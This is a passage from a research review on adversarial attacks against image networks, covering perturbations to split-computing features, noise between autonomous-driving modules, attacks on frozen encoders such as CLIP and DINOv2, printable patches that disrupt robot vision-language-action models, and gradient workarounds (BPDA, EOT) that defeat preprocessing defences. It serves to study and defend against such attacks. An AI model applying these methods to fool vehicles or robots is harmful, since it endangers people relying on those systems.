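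The theorem about compression combines two quantities: the label information that the features carry when the network generalises well, and a term of order |T||Y|/√n, where |T| is the size of the feature space, |Y| is the number of labels and n is the number of samples. Compression helps by shrinking |T|, but too much compression also removes label information. Zhang and colleagues treat |T| as proportional to the number of channels, the separate feature maps that a layer produces. If |T| instead counts the distinct feature vectors, as the cardinality of a set normally does, each additional 8-bit feature multiplies it by 256. The term would then soon exceed the roughly 10 bits needed to specify one of 1,000 classes, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The trade-off is still plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly experimental.

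### Ten attacks on split networks

Zhang and colleagues started with three standard image classifiers, VGG16, ResNet50 and ResNet152, and added a bottleneck to each to make three more. They tested all six on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using ten attacks. Four were white-box methods that follow the gradient, including FGSM and PGD. The other six were black-box methods, of which three use the classifier's scores and three use only its final decision.

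On ResNet152 with a bottleneck and a perturbation budget of ε = 0.01, all ten attacks succeeded less often against the features than against the image. The success rate was 57.49% lower on average, and 88% lower for Triangle Attack, one of the methods that use only the model's decision. The researchers then ran PGD and two black-box attacks on all six architectures at ε = 0.003. Every architecture was more resistant to attacks on features than to attacks on images, by an average of 58.33%.

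The black-box results are weaker evidence than they seem. Triangle Attack, Square Attack and EVO had the lowest success rates against features. Zhang and colleagues explain that these attacks search only a lower-dimensional part of the space of possible perturbations, which makes effective ones harder to find once the features are compressed. Because this is a limitation of the search, a damaging perturbation may still exist outside the part they search. PGD is more informative here because it can move every feature in whichever direction does the most harm.

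The comparison of six compression approaches used two of these limited searches, Square Attack and Triangle Attack, at ε = 0.05. Three of the approaches are different ways of training a bottleneck. Two others have no bottleneck and compress the data of an ordinary ResNet50, either with JPEG compression or by rounding each number to fewer bits. The sixth combines a bottleneck with data compression. Zhang and colleagues left out the gradient attacks because some of the training methods cause gradient masking. An adaptive attack that approximated the masked stages would have been a stronger test.

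In networks with a bottleneck, the average success rate was higher at the input than at the features, by 79.07% for Square Attack and 87.22% for Triangle Attack. For the two approaches without a bottleneck, the differences were 55.8% for Square Attack and 0.25% for Triangle Attack. Features that had gone through data compression but no bottleneck were therefore almost as vulnerable to Triangle Attack as pixels, so the other networks' protection against it came from the bottleneck or its training.

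Compressing the features further did not always make them harder to attack. A 12-channel bottleneck in ResNet152 cut the number of features by a factor of about 21 and lowered accuracy only slightly, from 78.31% to 77.47%. Attacks on these features succeeded less often than attacks on features in the original network. Going from 12 channels to 3 lowered accuracy to 70.01% but did not reduce the attack success rate any further. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the 3-channel features were more vulnerable because the network as a whole had become worse at its task.

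The results for depth come from PGD attacks on the image and on the features at three successive split points:

| Where the attacker adds the perturbation | Success rate, VGG16 (ε = 0.003) | Success rate, ResNet152 (ε = 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Features, first split point | 50.3% | 99.1% |
| Features, second split point | 22.3% | 98.5% |
| Features, third split point | 6.5% | 7.3% |

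In both networks, the attack's success rate falls with each deeper split, as the theorem predicts. Splitting VGG16 at the first point halves the rate, but splitting ResNet152 at either of the first two points barely lowers it. Almost all of ResNet152's protection comes at the deepest split, where the phone has to do most of the computation. The perturbation budget for ResNet152 was five times as large, so we can't tell from the table which network is more robust.

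### What a fixed budget means at each layer

The theorem compares attacks that cause equal information distortion, while the experiments compare attacks with equal numerical budgets. A change of units affects only the second comparison, as it did for the motion detector that summed its readings instead of averaging them. If the phone multiplies every feature by 10 before sending it and the server divides by 10 on arrival, the outputs and the label information in the features stay the same. But an attack in transit with ε = 0.003 then has only the effect that one with ε = 0.0003 had before.

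Networks of the kind in the experiments allow such rescaling even without an extra step at the split. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016), in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, used it for an unrelated purpose, applying the style of paintings to photographs. They took the 19-layer VGG network, a close relative of VGG16, and scaled its weights so that each filter had an average activation of one over images and positions. As they note, this is possible "without changing its output" because the network contains only ReLU activations, with no normalisation or pooling across feature maps. For any positive c,

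ReLU(c · z) = c · ReLU(z)

so multiplying one layer's weights and biases by c and dividing the next layer's weights by c leaves the result the same. Gatys and colleagues chose a separate factor for each filter. The relative sizes of features within a layer are therefore as arbitrary as their overall size, and a single l∞ budget for the whole layer may be tiny for one filter and enormous for another.

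This makes the depth results hard to interpret. A success rate of 6.5% at VGG16's third split point could mean that its last layers are insensitive to small changes, or that typical feature values there are so large that a change of 0.003 is negligible. To tell these apart, one would have to express the budget relative to the features' scale, such as their standard deviation or the distance between classes. Bottlenecks raise the same problem, since each is a newly trained layer whose outputs can have a different typical size.

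For l2 attacks, Zhang and colleagues did adjust the budget for the number of features. They define ε as the mean squared change per number, so a perturbation can have length √(εd) for d inputs and √(εt) for t features. At ε = 0.003, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs and allows a perturbation of length 21.3, whereas 10,000 features would allow one of length 5.5. This corrects for the count but not for the units, because a change of 0.05 may still be large for one feature and negligible for another. ε also means different things under the two norms. An l2 budget of 0.003 permits a typical change of about 0.055 per number, which is 18 times the largest change permitted by an l∞ budget of 0.003.

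The objection means that the gap between the input and feature success rates depends partly on units that nobody chose with security in mind. It does not imply that features are easier to attack than images, and it does not affect comparisons at one split point of one network, such as the one between PGD and Triangle Attack.

### Setting the budget from what input attacks do

One way round the problem is to measure how far input attacks actually move the features and base the feature budget on that. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, did this for image classifiers trained on adversarial examples. Let hᵢ(x) be the features at layer i for an image x, and x′ an adversarial version of the image. Their budget for layer i is proportional to the average, over the test images, of

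‖hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x′)‖∞

If someone multiplies the features by 10, the budget grows tenfold too, and the result of the attack stays the same.

With budgets set this way, the ranking reversed. In adversarially trained models, PGD attacks lowered accuracy more when applied to hidden layers than to the image. The pattern held on every dataset tested, including handwritten digits, house numbers and small photographs. Accuracy generally fell as the attacked layer got deeper, but recovered somewhat in the last few layers.

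This method partly predetermines its result. If the constant of proportionality is one, a feature attacker can reproduce the change that a typical adversarial image causes, and can also choose among many changes that no image within the input budget would produce, so the feature attack should be at least about as strong. The fixed budgets in the split-computing study don't favor one attack in this way, but they lack a meaningful scale. The two studies also used different networks. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand perturbed images, but the early layers may do this by suppressing the perturbation, which doesn't protect against an attacker who bypasses those layers.

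Kumari and colleagues estimated Lipschitz constants near the test images. The constant for the whole network was lower after adversarial training than after ordinary training, but the later layers taken alone showed no such pattern. They estimated the constants by adding noise, which tends to miss the directions in which the output changes most, so the true constants may be larger.

They then used this weakness to improve adversarially trained models, training them for a few more passes through the data with PGD perturbations at one hidden layer as well as at the image. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack on the image rose to 53.04%, compared with 46.19% after the same amount of additional ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, it rose from 22.21% to 26.41%. Adding random noise to the features instead made hardly any difference.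 So training with hidden-layer perturbations, including some that no image could cause, helped the network resist attacks on the image.

An attacker who controls only the image can also exploit this weakness, at least partly. Kumari and colleagues first computed a damaging change to the features, then searched for a small image perturbation that brought the features as close as possible to that target, and repeated the two steps. On handwritten digits, this reduced accuracy to 90.78%, slightly below the 92.52% under ordinary PGD. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two attacks were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Aiming at the features thus works about as well as aiming at the output, but not much better, presumably because a small change to the image cannot fully produce the most harmful feature changes.

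### Noise between the modules of a driving system

In driving software, learned components pass features to one another at several points. UniAD, an end-to-end driving model, takes camera images and passes features through modules that track other road users, map the road, predict motion and plan the car's path. In *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) perturbed the image and four kinds of features passed between the modules: those for tracked road users, the map, predicted motion and the car's own intentions. They updated all five perturbations together over ten PGD-like steps to increase the modules' combined loss. They left out the map of occupied space because the model uses it only in a final correction step that has no gradient.

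On the nuScenes dataset of recorded drives, UniAD's planned path normally differed from the true one by an average of 1.09 metres. Image noise optimised for each input raised this to 2.90 metres, and noise both at the image and between the modules raised it to 5.37 metres. The collision rate rose from 0.32% to 2.27% and then to 4.33%. Image noise alone had already cut the main tracking score from 0.367 to 0.008, so most of the additional damage must have come from the attack on the later modules. For example, the average error in predicting other vehicles' paths rose from 1.424 to 2.985 when the attacker could alter features as well.

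These results show that attacking the features passed between modules can do harm that attacking the image alone does not. They do not show which of the two is more fragile, because Wang and colleagues compared image noise with image noise plus feature noise, so the second attacker had every option of the first and four more. A comparison at equal strength would also have needed a way to convert between perturbation sizes in pixels and in features. The attack does this by penalizing the size of each perturbation, with a weight 25 times as large for each set of features as for the image. The researchers chose that ratio, and a different one could have produced a different balance of damage.

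A companion defense trains driving models on noise at several modules at once, and its designers had to set a separate perturbation budget for the tracking features, 0.8 compared with 0.1 for the others. These models did 5% to 10% better under attack than models with common forms of adversarial training. The need for separate budgets implies that a perturbation of a given size has different effects in different parts of a network. The eightfold difference may reflect the tracking features' typical size, their importance to the planner or what made training work, so it does not show that they are eight times as robust.

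Dividing a driving system into modules also does not automatically protect it from attacks on the image. *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, examines a simulated car in which one network marks the lane and a second predicts the steering angle. The second network receives both the lane markings and the original RGB image. Someone who perturbs the image can therefore influence the steering through the extracted lane markings and through the image itself.

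### What attackers can do with intercepted features

A small limit on the perturbation makes sense for images because people might notice a large change. They do not normally look at the features that a phone sends to a server. An attacker who can rewrite those features has no obvious reason to stop at a change of 0.003 per number and could replace the features of a stop sign with those of a dog. The limit becomes realistic if the server checks incoming features for unusual values, or if the attacker can only interfere weakly with the signal. Otherwise, the sensitivity of the head matters much less than whether the server can verify who sent the data.

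Faulty hardware can also corrupt features, which complicates checking for unusual values. *AI-based Classification of Adversarial Attacks vs. Hardware Fault Corruptions* (Esposito, Magliano and colleagues, 2025) examines how to tell the two apart in split computing. *Resilience of Entropy Model in Distributed Neural Networks* (Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, 2024) studies the model that encodes features for transmission rather than the classifier. This model encodes different features into bit streams of different lengths, so a perturbation could make transmissions longer and slower even if the server still recognises the object, an effect that an attack success rate would not measure.

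An attacker who can read a split network's features but not change them can still use them to attack the input. Zhang and colleagues restricted their gradient attacks to the white-box setting partly because features differ from model to model, so an outsider would have to build many substitute networks. Rossolini, Brau and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning*, found a way to build substitutes from the transmitted features. A phone sends its features as one long list of numbers. The attacker uses simple statistics to recover their original arrangement, then trains a substitute network to produce the same features. Adversarial images made for this substitute were far more likely to fool the real system.

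The attacker may not need to intercept anything, because the first layers run on a device that people can buy and take apart, while the rest stay on the server. Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who knows only those first layers and uses them to compute a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many images. The pattern steers important features on the device, which causes wrong predictions in the part of the network that the attacker has never seen.

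Intercepted features can also reveal the original picture. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) describes an attack that learns to reconstruct images from fewer than 4,096 pairs of images and features, less than 0.32% of the ImageNet training set. This is a threat to privacy and doesn't measure robustness, but it is relevant to the idea that extraction removes small perturbations by discarding detail. Gatys and colleagues had found that they could reconstruct images almost perfectly from the lower layers of VGG, while the higher layers lost exact pixel values but kept the objects and their arrangement. A network split early to save the phone's battery therefore sends features that still contain most of the picture.

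## Do learned image features suppress perturbations made in the pixels?

Ordinary training makes an image network insensitive to random noise but not to adversarial perturbations. The raw input here is the RGB image, and the attacker changes only its pixels.

### Frozen features on the iCub robot

The iCub is a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects that a person shows it and names. It lacks the computing power to retrain a deep network for every new object, so its vision system uses a network already trained on ImageNet photographs and never changes that network's weights. The system passes each image through the network and takes the 4,096 values of a late layer as features. Only a small classifier on top of these features learns from the person's corrections.

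Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, measured how far a change in the pixels moves these features. They altered each training image by an l2 distance of 10, once at random and once in an adversarial direction. The random changes moved the features by 0.022 on average and the adversarial ones by 2.386, more than 100 times as far. This ratio is more informative than either number because it does not depend on the features' units.

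Freezing the network did not hinder the attack. Melis and colleagues multiplied the gradient of the classifier with respect to the features by the gradient of the features with respect to the pixels to find how to change the image. In one example, they changed only the pixels on the label of a detergent bottle, as a sticker could, and the classifier no longer recognised the bottle.

Melis and colleagues then asked whether a better classifier could solve the problem without any change to the network. The answer depends on where the attacked image lands in feature space. Some attacked images land in regions with hardly any training examples, which the original classifier has assigned to a class more or less arbitrarily. A classifier can learn to reject these images. They built one whose scores fall with distance from the training data and which gives no answer if no class gets a positive score,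 so the robot can ask a person for help. An attacker needed much larger perturbations to fool this classifier as often as the original one.

When the allowed perturbation was large enough, though, the attacked images moved from the empty regions to sit among the training examples of another class. No classifier using those features can then tell a disguised detergent bottle from a real cup, a kind of conflict that Bhagoji and colleagues later formalised. The only remedy is to retrain the network so that it produces different features. The rejecting classifier may also be easier to evade than these results suggest. The attack widened the gap between two classes' scores, which does not require either score to be positive, so an attack that also aimed to avoid rejection might have succeeded with a smaller perturbation.

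### Where in the network the perturbation grows

Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, followed perturbations through a vision transformer layer by layer. This type of network cuts an image into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and updates the tokens in every layer. An extra token summarises the whole image. The researchers perturbed each of 500 images until its final summary token closely matched that of an unrelated image. They then compared the clean and perturbed versions at each of the 12 layers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. This measure ignores overall scale, so it avoids the problem of units.

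In the first three layers, 80% to 100% of the patch tokens had a similarity above 0.8 between the two versions. The versions gradually became less similar over the next six layers and diverged sharply in the last three, where the summary token came to resemble that of the unrelated image.

Probes of CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, show a similar delay. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects one concept, such as "sphere", from the activations of one layer. When repeated FGSM steps made a fruit classifier built on CLIP mistake a lemon for a tomato, the last layer's probe for an oval shape gradually switched off and its "sphere" probe switched on. The "sphere" probes at the first layer and halfway through the network did not change. When the attack made the classifier mistake a lemon for a banana, the "yellow" probes stayed on throughout,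 since both fruits are yellow. These are single examples, and the probes may not measure exactly the concepts they are named after. A defender could look for disagreement between early and late probes, but an adaptive attack could be designed to keep them in agreement.

Both attacks targeted the end of the network, so a successful attack would produce a large change there whether or not the late layers are the weak part. The late layers may only be amplifying a difference that earlier layers should have removed. Testing this requires changing some layers and leaving others alone.

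### Retraining one block at a time

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided each network into six blocks and trained the whole network on either clean or adversarial images. They then reset all the blocks before or after a chosen cut-off to random weights and retrained them on the other kind of image, keeping the remaining blocks frozen. This gives four cases, with adversarial or ordinary retraining either before or after the cut-off.

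The experiments used two networks from each of two families, ResNet and VGG, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images. Training used seven-step PGD with an l∞ budget of 8/255, and testing used 200 steps. The experiments on the full ImageNet dataset used only a ResNet50, trained with a one-step attack that requires less computation and a budget of 4/255.

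On CIFAR-10, a network was robust only if its early blocks had been trained on adversarial images. Retraining only the late blocks of an ordinary network on such images did not make it robust. Ordinary retraining of just the first two blocks of a robust network destroyed its robustness but hardly affected its accuracy on clean images. In a finer test on ResNet18, the benefit of adversarial retraining levelled off after the first seven layers, and the first layer gave the largest single gain.

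Later blocks mattered more on the larger images of Imagenette, and on ImageNet the middle blocks also mattered a great deal. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that the first blocks of the ImageNet network contain too few of its weights to provide robustness alone. Their conclusion that retraining the early layers is "both necessary and sufficient" therefore fits CIFAR-10 better than the kind of images a car or robot uses.

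They also compared the features themselves, taking 100 feature vectors at random positions from each of 1,000 images and projecting them onto a two-dimensional map on which similar vectors lie close together. In an ordinary ResNet50, clean and attacked features already formed visibly different distributions after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. In an adversarially trained network, the two distributions nearly coincided at every depth. Two other projection methods showed the same pattern.

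This can be true even though Islam and colleagues found high similarity in early layers, because a perturbed token can stay close to its clean version and still move in a consistent direction. Over thousands of tokens, such a shift produces a different distribution. The networks also differed, and one ResNet block contains several layers.

Attacked features from different classes probably overlap, so the later layers can't separate them reliably. If the attacked features only differed from clean ones, the later layers could have learned to label them correctly during adversarial retraining of the late blocks, but that retraining failed.

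These results are evidence that feature extraction does not naturally suppress perturbations. An ordinary extractor passes the perturbation on, but an extractor trained on adversarial images suppresses much of it. The results are consistent with the split-computing experiments, in which the last layers of a network tolerated small changes made directly to the features, because a change in the pixels can move the features further. Suppose that the iCub's classifier tolerates any change in its features of length up to 1. An attacker who adds a change of length 0.5 to the features fails, but one who moves the pixels by a distance of 10 can move the features by about 2.4, which may be enough to change the label. Siddiqui and Breuel limited the change in each pixel but not how far the features could move.

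### Pixel attacks guided by hidden features

Some networks trained to resist attack kept their high accuracy under PGD even though their hidden features were easy to disturb. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, turned this into a stronger attack on the image. They first train a small classifier to predict the label from the features of one hidden layer, without altering the network. At each step, the attack then follows the gradient of a loss computed from a mixture of two sets of scores:

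β · h(z) + (1 − β) · f(x)

Here f(x) is the network's output, z is the hidden features, and h(z) is the small classifier's output. The attacker tries several values of β between 0 and 1. If the small classifier is already wrong, the attack concentrates on the network's output.

In a preliminary test on seven defended networks, images designed to fool only a hidden layer's classifier often also fooled the whole network. The full method lowered the measured accuracy of many published defences. The table compares it with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that do not use hidden features, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

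| Defence | Accuracy its developers reported | Under AutoAttack | Under LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 52.94% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 35.94% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% | 35.14% |
| Stylized adversarial defense | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.09% |
| Manifold regularization | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.21% |

AutoAttack alone produces most of the drop from the reported accuracy, so the main problem was that the original tests were too weak. LAFEAT lowers accuracy further, but usually by less than one percentage point. Besides hidden features, it uses a new loss function, a schedule of shrinking steps and a separate attempt for each wrong label, so hidden features do not account for the whole difference. Still, when Yu and colleagues added these four techniques in different orders, hidden features always brought the largest improvement. They seem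 to help mainly by giving the attacker a more useful gradient where the output's gradient is misleading. That may be why the similar attack by Kumari and colleagues gained so little over PGD on adversarially trained networks, where gradient masking is less of a problem.

### One perturbation, many tasks

The iCub's design has since become common. Developers of robots and driving systems often start from a foundation encoder, a large general-purpose image network trained on a huge collection of pictures, such as CLIP or Meta's DINOv2. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robot models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, reports that developers usually freeze the encoder or adjust it only slightly. This preserves what it learned from web-scale data and leaves fewer weights to train. *The Constant Eye* (2026) applies a frozen DINOv3 to driving so that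 the planner cannot learn to rely on superficial visual cues, but it studies changes in appearance, not attacks. *StableVLA* (2026) points out, however, that noise in the image passes through the frozen encoder, and that the small networks that usually connect the encoder to the rest of the robot's model have no mechanism for suppressing it.

A shared encoder also lets an attacker prepare one perturbation without knowing what the features will be used for. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) used 50 steps of PGD to minimize the cosine similarity between the features of the attacked image and those of the original, after subtracting the average feature vector. The calculation used no head or label. The typical change per pixel value was about 1% of the brightness range.

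On the smallest DINOv2 model, this attack reduced classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1%. It also cut the score for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, from 81.4 to 11.6. An attack designed only for segmentation did slightly more damage to segmentation but left classification accuracy at 40.6%. Ordinary image processing had little effect, with accuracy still at 95.8% after heavy JPEG compression and 94.5% after blurring.

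Other encoders and tasks were vulnerable too. CLIP's accuracy at choosing a label for an unfamiliar image fell from 55.95% to 0.03%. In PaliGemma, which connects a frozen encoder called SigLIP to a much larger language model, accuracy on yes-or-no questions about images fell from 95.9% to 76.0%, and a standard score for captions fell from 131.4 to 16.4. Pulfer and colleagues computed the attack without using the language model. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) achieved a similar effect on several tasks by making encoders attend to irrelevant parts of the image.

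The attacker does need to know the encoder, since attack images made for one encoder usually had little effect on another. Attacks transferred more often, though inconsistently, between models of different sizes from the same family. Pulfer and colleagues also tested encoders that developers had adapted to a new task. When a DINOv2 model was fully retrained, its accuracy under an attack made for the public version was 92.4%. When it was adapted with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, accuracy was 10.4%. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) is also motivated by the difficulty of transferring attacks to adapted encoders. It finds that existing attacks on CLIP do not generalise well between tasks that require a label for the whole image and tasks that require fine detail.

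Evidence from driving is consistent with this. *Off the Rails* (2026) computed a single perturbation for each of four driving planners and applied it to the other three. The perturbations barely transferred between different types of architecture and transferred partially within one family. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a camouflage pattern that disrupts an encoder's features and degrades performance on several driving tasks at once, but the pattern also works mainly when the attacker knows the model.

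*Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) reports that two vision-language models, NVILA and Qwen-VL, kept about 98% and 83% accuracy on adversarial driving images without adversarial training. Poor transfer may also explain this result. If the images were made to fool other networks, the result is weak evidence of how well either model would resist an attacker who used its weights, which are public.

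The effect of an encoder's size on its robustness is unclear. Pulfer and colleagues found the largest DINOv2 model somewhat harder to attack than the smaller ones in an image search task, although its score fell from 85.2 to 7.4. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) found the smallest of three DINOv2 models the most robust at spotting defects in manufactured objects. It suggests that deeper networks amplify small changes more.

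### Attacking and repairing a robot's encoder

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents a patch that an attacker could print and place in front of a robot's camera. Computing the patch requires only the encoders of the robot's model. The patch covered about 5% of the image. It pushes the image features away from the values they have without the patch and disturbs their similarity to the features of the written instruction.

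In LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the model OpenVLA normally failed 12% to 48% of the time, depending on the type of task. It failed 35% to 75% of the time with a patch of random noise and every time with the adversarial patch. Two earlier attacks that also required the weights of OpenVLA's language model did no better, so knowing the rest of the system gave the attacker no advantage. Two newer models that also use a camera on the robot's wrist were harder to disrupt, failing 30% to 86% of the time. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) optimised whole images instead of patches to make robots stop moving. They succeeded 76.2% of the time on average, and a single image worked with many different instructions.

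If the weakness is in the encoder, repairing the encoder should help even when nothing else changes. Xu and colleagues trained OpenVLA's encoder to give patched images the features that the original encoder gave the clean versions, and to keep the features of clean images the same. The language model could then use the new encoder without retraining, although *Dithering Defense* (2026) argues that a frozen encoder inside a larger model cannot be adversarially trained without retraining the whole model. The average failure rate under their patch fell from 100% to 65.8%, while the failure rate without a patch rose by less than two percentage points.

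Robust encoders can be useful beyond the task they were trained on. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) used a single linear layer to connect several robust image classifiers to CLIP's feature space. The classifiers trained on the largest amounts of adversarial data were the most robust at recognising categories from text descriptions alone. Robustness doesn't have to reduce performance on clean images. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), adversarial training made CLIP and DINO encoders 3% to 7% better at predicting which of two images people would consider more similar to a third.

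Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, transferred robustness from two types of robot task to a third. For each of the first two, they trained an encoder to resist the patch of Xu and colleagues and subtracted the encoder's original weights from its new ones. They then averaged the two differences, rescaled the average to the typical length of the two differences, and added it to the encoder weights of a robot model for the third type of task. This works only if all the encoders share the same architecture and starting weights. The table gives success rates for OpenVLA-OFT, one of the two-camera models, with a patch in both views.

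| Tasks | Encoder | Patch made for the original model | Patch made for the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Original | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Goal | With transferred repair | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| Goal | Adversarially trained on these tasks | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Long | Original | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Long | With transferred repair | 79.4% | 46.6% |
| Long | Adversarially trained on these tasks | 85.2% | 43.8% |

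Changing only the encoder restored much of the robot's performance, as expected from the block-by-block experiments. The last column is the better guide to security, and on the Long tasks, which have many steps, even the repaired robots failed more than half the time.

The repaired encoders had also learned to suppress only one kind of adversarial pattern. On the Goal tasks, the older OpenVLA with a transferred repair succeeded 59.2% of the time against the patch it was trained to resist, but 2.0% of the time against a patch that targets the model's attention. With a repair from a different training method, it succeeded 72.4% of the time against the first patch and 71.8% against the second.

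Zhang and colleagues also tested the transferred repair on a real robot arm, with 100 attempts at each of four tasks. The unmodified models succeeded in 68.0% of attempts without a patch and 20.3% with a printed one. The repair raised the success rate with a patch to 45.8%. The printed patches were designed for the unmodified models, so patches designed for the repaired models would probably lower their success rate further.

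## Do processing steps before the network remove adversarial patterns from images?

An image usually passes through several processing steps before a neural network computes features from it. The camera's image signal processor (ISP) turns RAW data into an RGB image, and software often compresses or resizes the result. Designers can also add steps solely to remove adversarial patterns.

### What the image signal processor does to a fine pattern

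*Adversarial RAW* (Li and Chen, 2022) lists the usual stages of an image signal processor (ISP) as white balance and gain, demosaicing, denoising, colour and tone correction, and compression. Demosaicing estimates each pixel's two missing colours from its neighbours, which mixes a change in one pixel with the values around it. Denoising averages similar pixels, so a pattern that alternates between neighbouring pixels partly cancels.

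Tone correction can weaken or strengthen an adversarial pattern. A typical tone curve raises each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 1/2.2. This shrinks a small change by about half in bright areas (at 0.8) but more than doubles it in dark ones (at 0.05). Sharpening, which many image signal processors apply at the same stage, amplifies fine patterns.

JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, with the heaviest rounding for the finest patterns, which can remove a weak, fine perturbation.

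An image signal processor (ISP) can only affect perturbations that are already in its input. An attacker who edits the RGB image afterwards bypasses the ISP, so defenders have tried adding similar processing steps just before the network.

### Rounding, smoothing and JPEG as defences

In 2018, Guo, Rana, Cisse and van der Maaten tested five processing steps for removing adversarial patterns from ImageNet photographs. The five included JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction (which leaves fewer brightness levels per colour), and a smoothing method that deletes random pixels and fills the gaps so that neighbouring pixels differ as little as possible. The best of the five kept accuracy above 60% under the strongest attack in the study.

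Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 0% with perturbations no larger than the smallest in the original study. They could also make the classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label every time. Their attacker knew the classifier's weights and how the defence worked, but not the random choices the defence would make for a particular image.

Let g be the processing step and f the classifier, so that the system computes f(g(x)). Because g is supposed to return an image that looks like the original, g(x) is close to x. The attacker can therefore pretend that g does nothing when computing the gradient:

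∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

This is the simplest form of Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which approximates a step only when computing the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used the approximation to compute the output, the attack was far less effective or failed completely, because it was optimised against a system without the real step.

For example, suppose a processing step rounds each pixel value to the nearest ten. The head adds up the rounded values and reports an obstacle if the total exceeds 215. Three pixels have the values 62, 64 and 72, which round to 60, 60 and 70 and give a total of 190. The attacker may change each value by up to 4. A tiny change to any pixel leaves its rounded value the same, so the true gradient is zero and PGD never changes the pixels.

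With BPDA, the attacker treats the rounding as if it returned its input unchanged. The total then appears to rise by 1 whenever a pixel rises by 1, so PGD raises all three pixels. A first step of 2 gives 64, 66 and 74, which round to 60, 70 and 70, for a total of 200. A second step gives 66, 68 and 76, which round to 70, 70 and 80, for a total of 220. The head now reports an obstacle that does not exist.

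Without rounding, this attack would have failed, because the total would have risen only from 198 to 210. Rounding enlarged the change from 12 to 30. If the pixels had started at 56, 56 and 66, rounding would have erased the perturbation, since the attacker could have raised them only to 60, 60 and 70. Rounding erases some perturbations and enlarges others, and an attacker with thousands of pixels to choose from can usually find enough near a rounding boundary.

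### Random processing steps

Against defences that process each image in a randomly chosen way, the attacker averages the gradient over many choices of the transformation t, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT):

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

One 2018 defence enlarged each image by a random amount and padded it with zeros at random. Its designers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they thought it was computationally impossible for an attack to cover many more of the random choices. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% using Expectation over Transformation (EOT), even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

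Defenders can also test their own defences with weak versions of these attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defence that masks random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its designers had used BPDA to approximate the gradient of the whole process, although only the reconstruction lacks a usable gradient. They also did not average over the random masks. An attack that combined BPDA with EOT reduced accuracy below what adversarial training achieves alone.

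Thermometer encoding looked robust because it was tested against weak attacks. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and 80% when they combined it with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's hard steps with ramps when computing the gradient, and reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone gives about 50%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. This happened because the attacks used in training could not find the worst perturbations, so the network did not learn to resist stronger attacks.

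JPEG compression still stops attackers who do not expect it. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, attacked Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, as it answered questions about text in photographs. They made their perturbations resistant to JPEG at qualities from 60 to 95. When the defender compressed the images to quality 20, accuracy was 70.6%. It fell to 58.5% when the attacker, knowing only that the defence might involve JPEG, also prepared for qualities down to 10.

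### Mapping an attacked image back to RAW

Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021), in *All You Need is RAW*, use the ISP as a defence. They assume that an attacker has perturbed a finished RGB image, and they convert the image to RAW and back before the classifier receives it. Genuine RAW data have statistical regularities that come from the lens, the colour filters and the sensor's noise. A network trained to produce such data may leave out an adversarial pattern because the pattern does not fit them.

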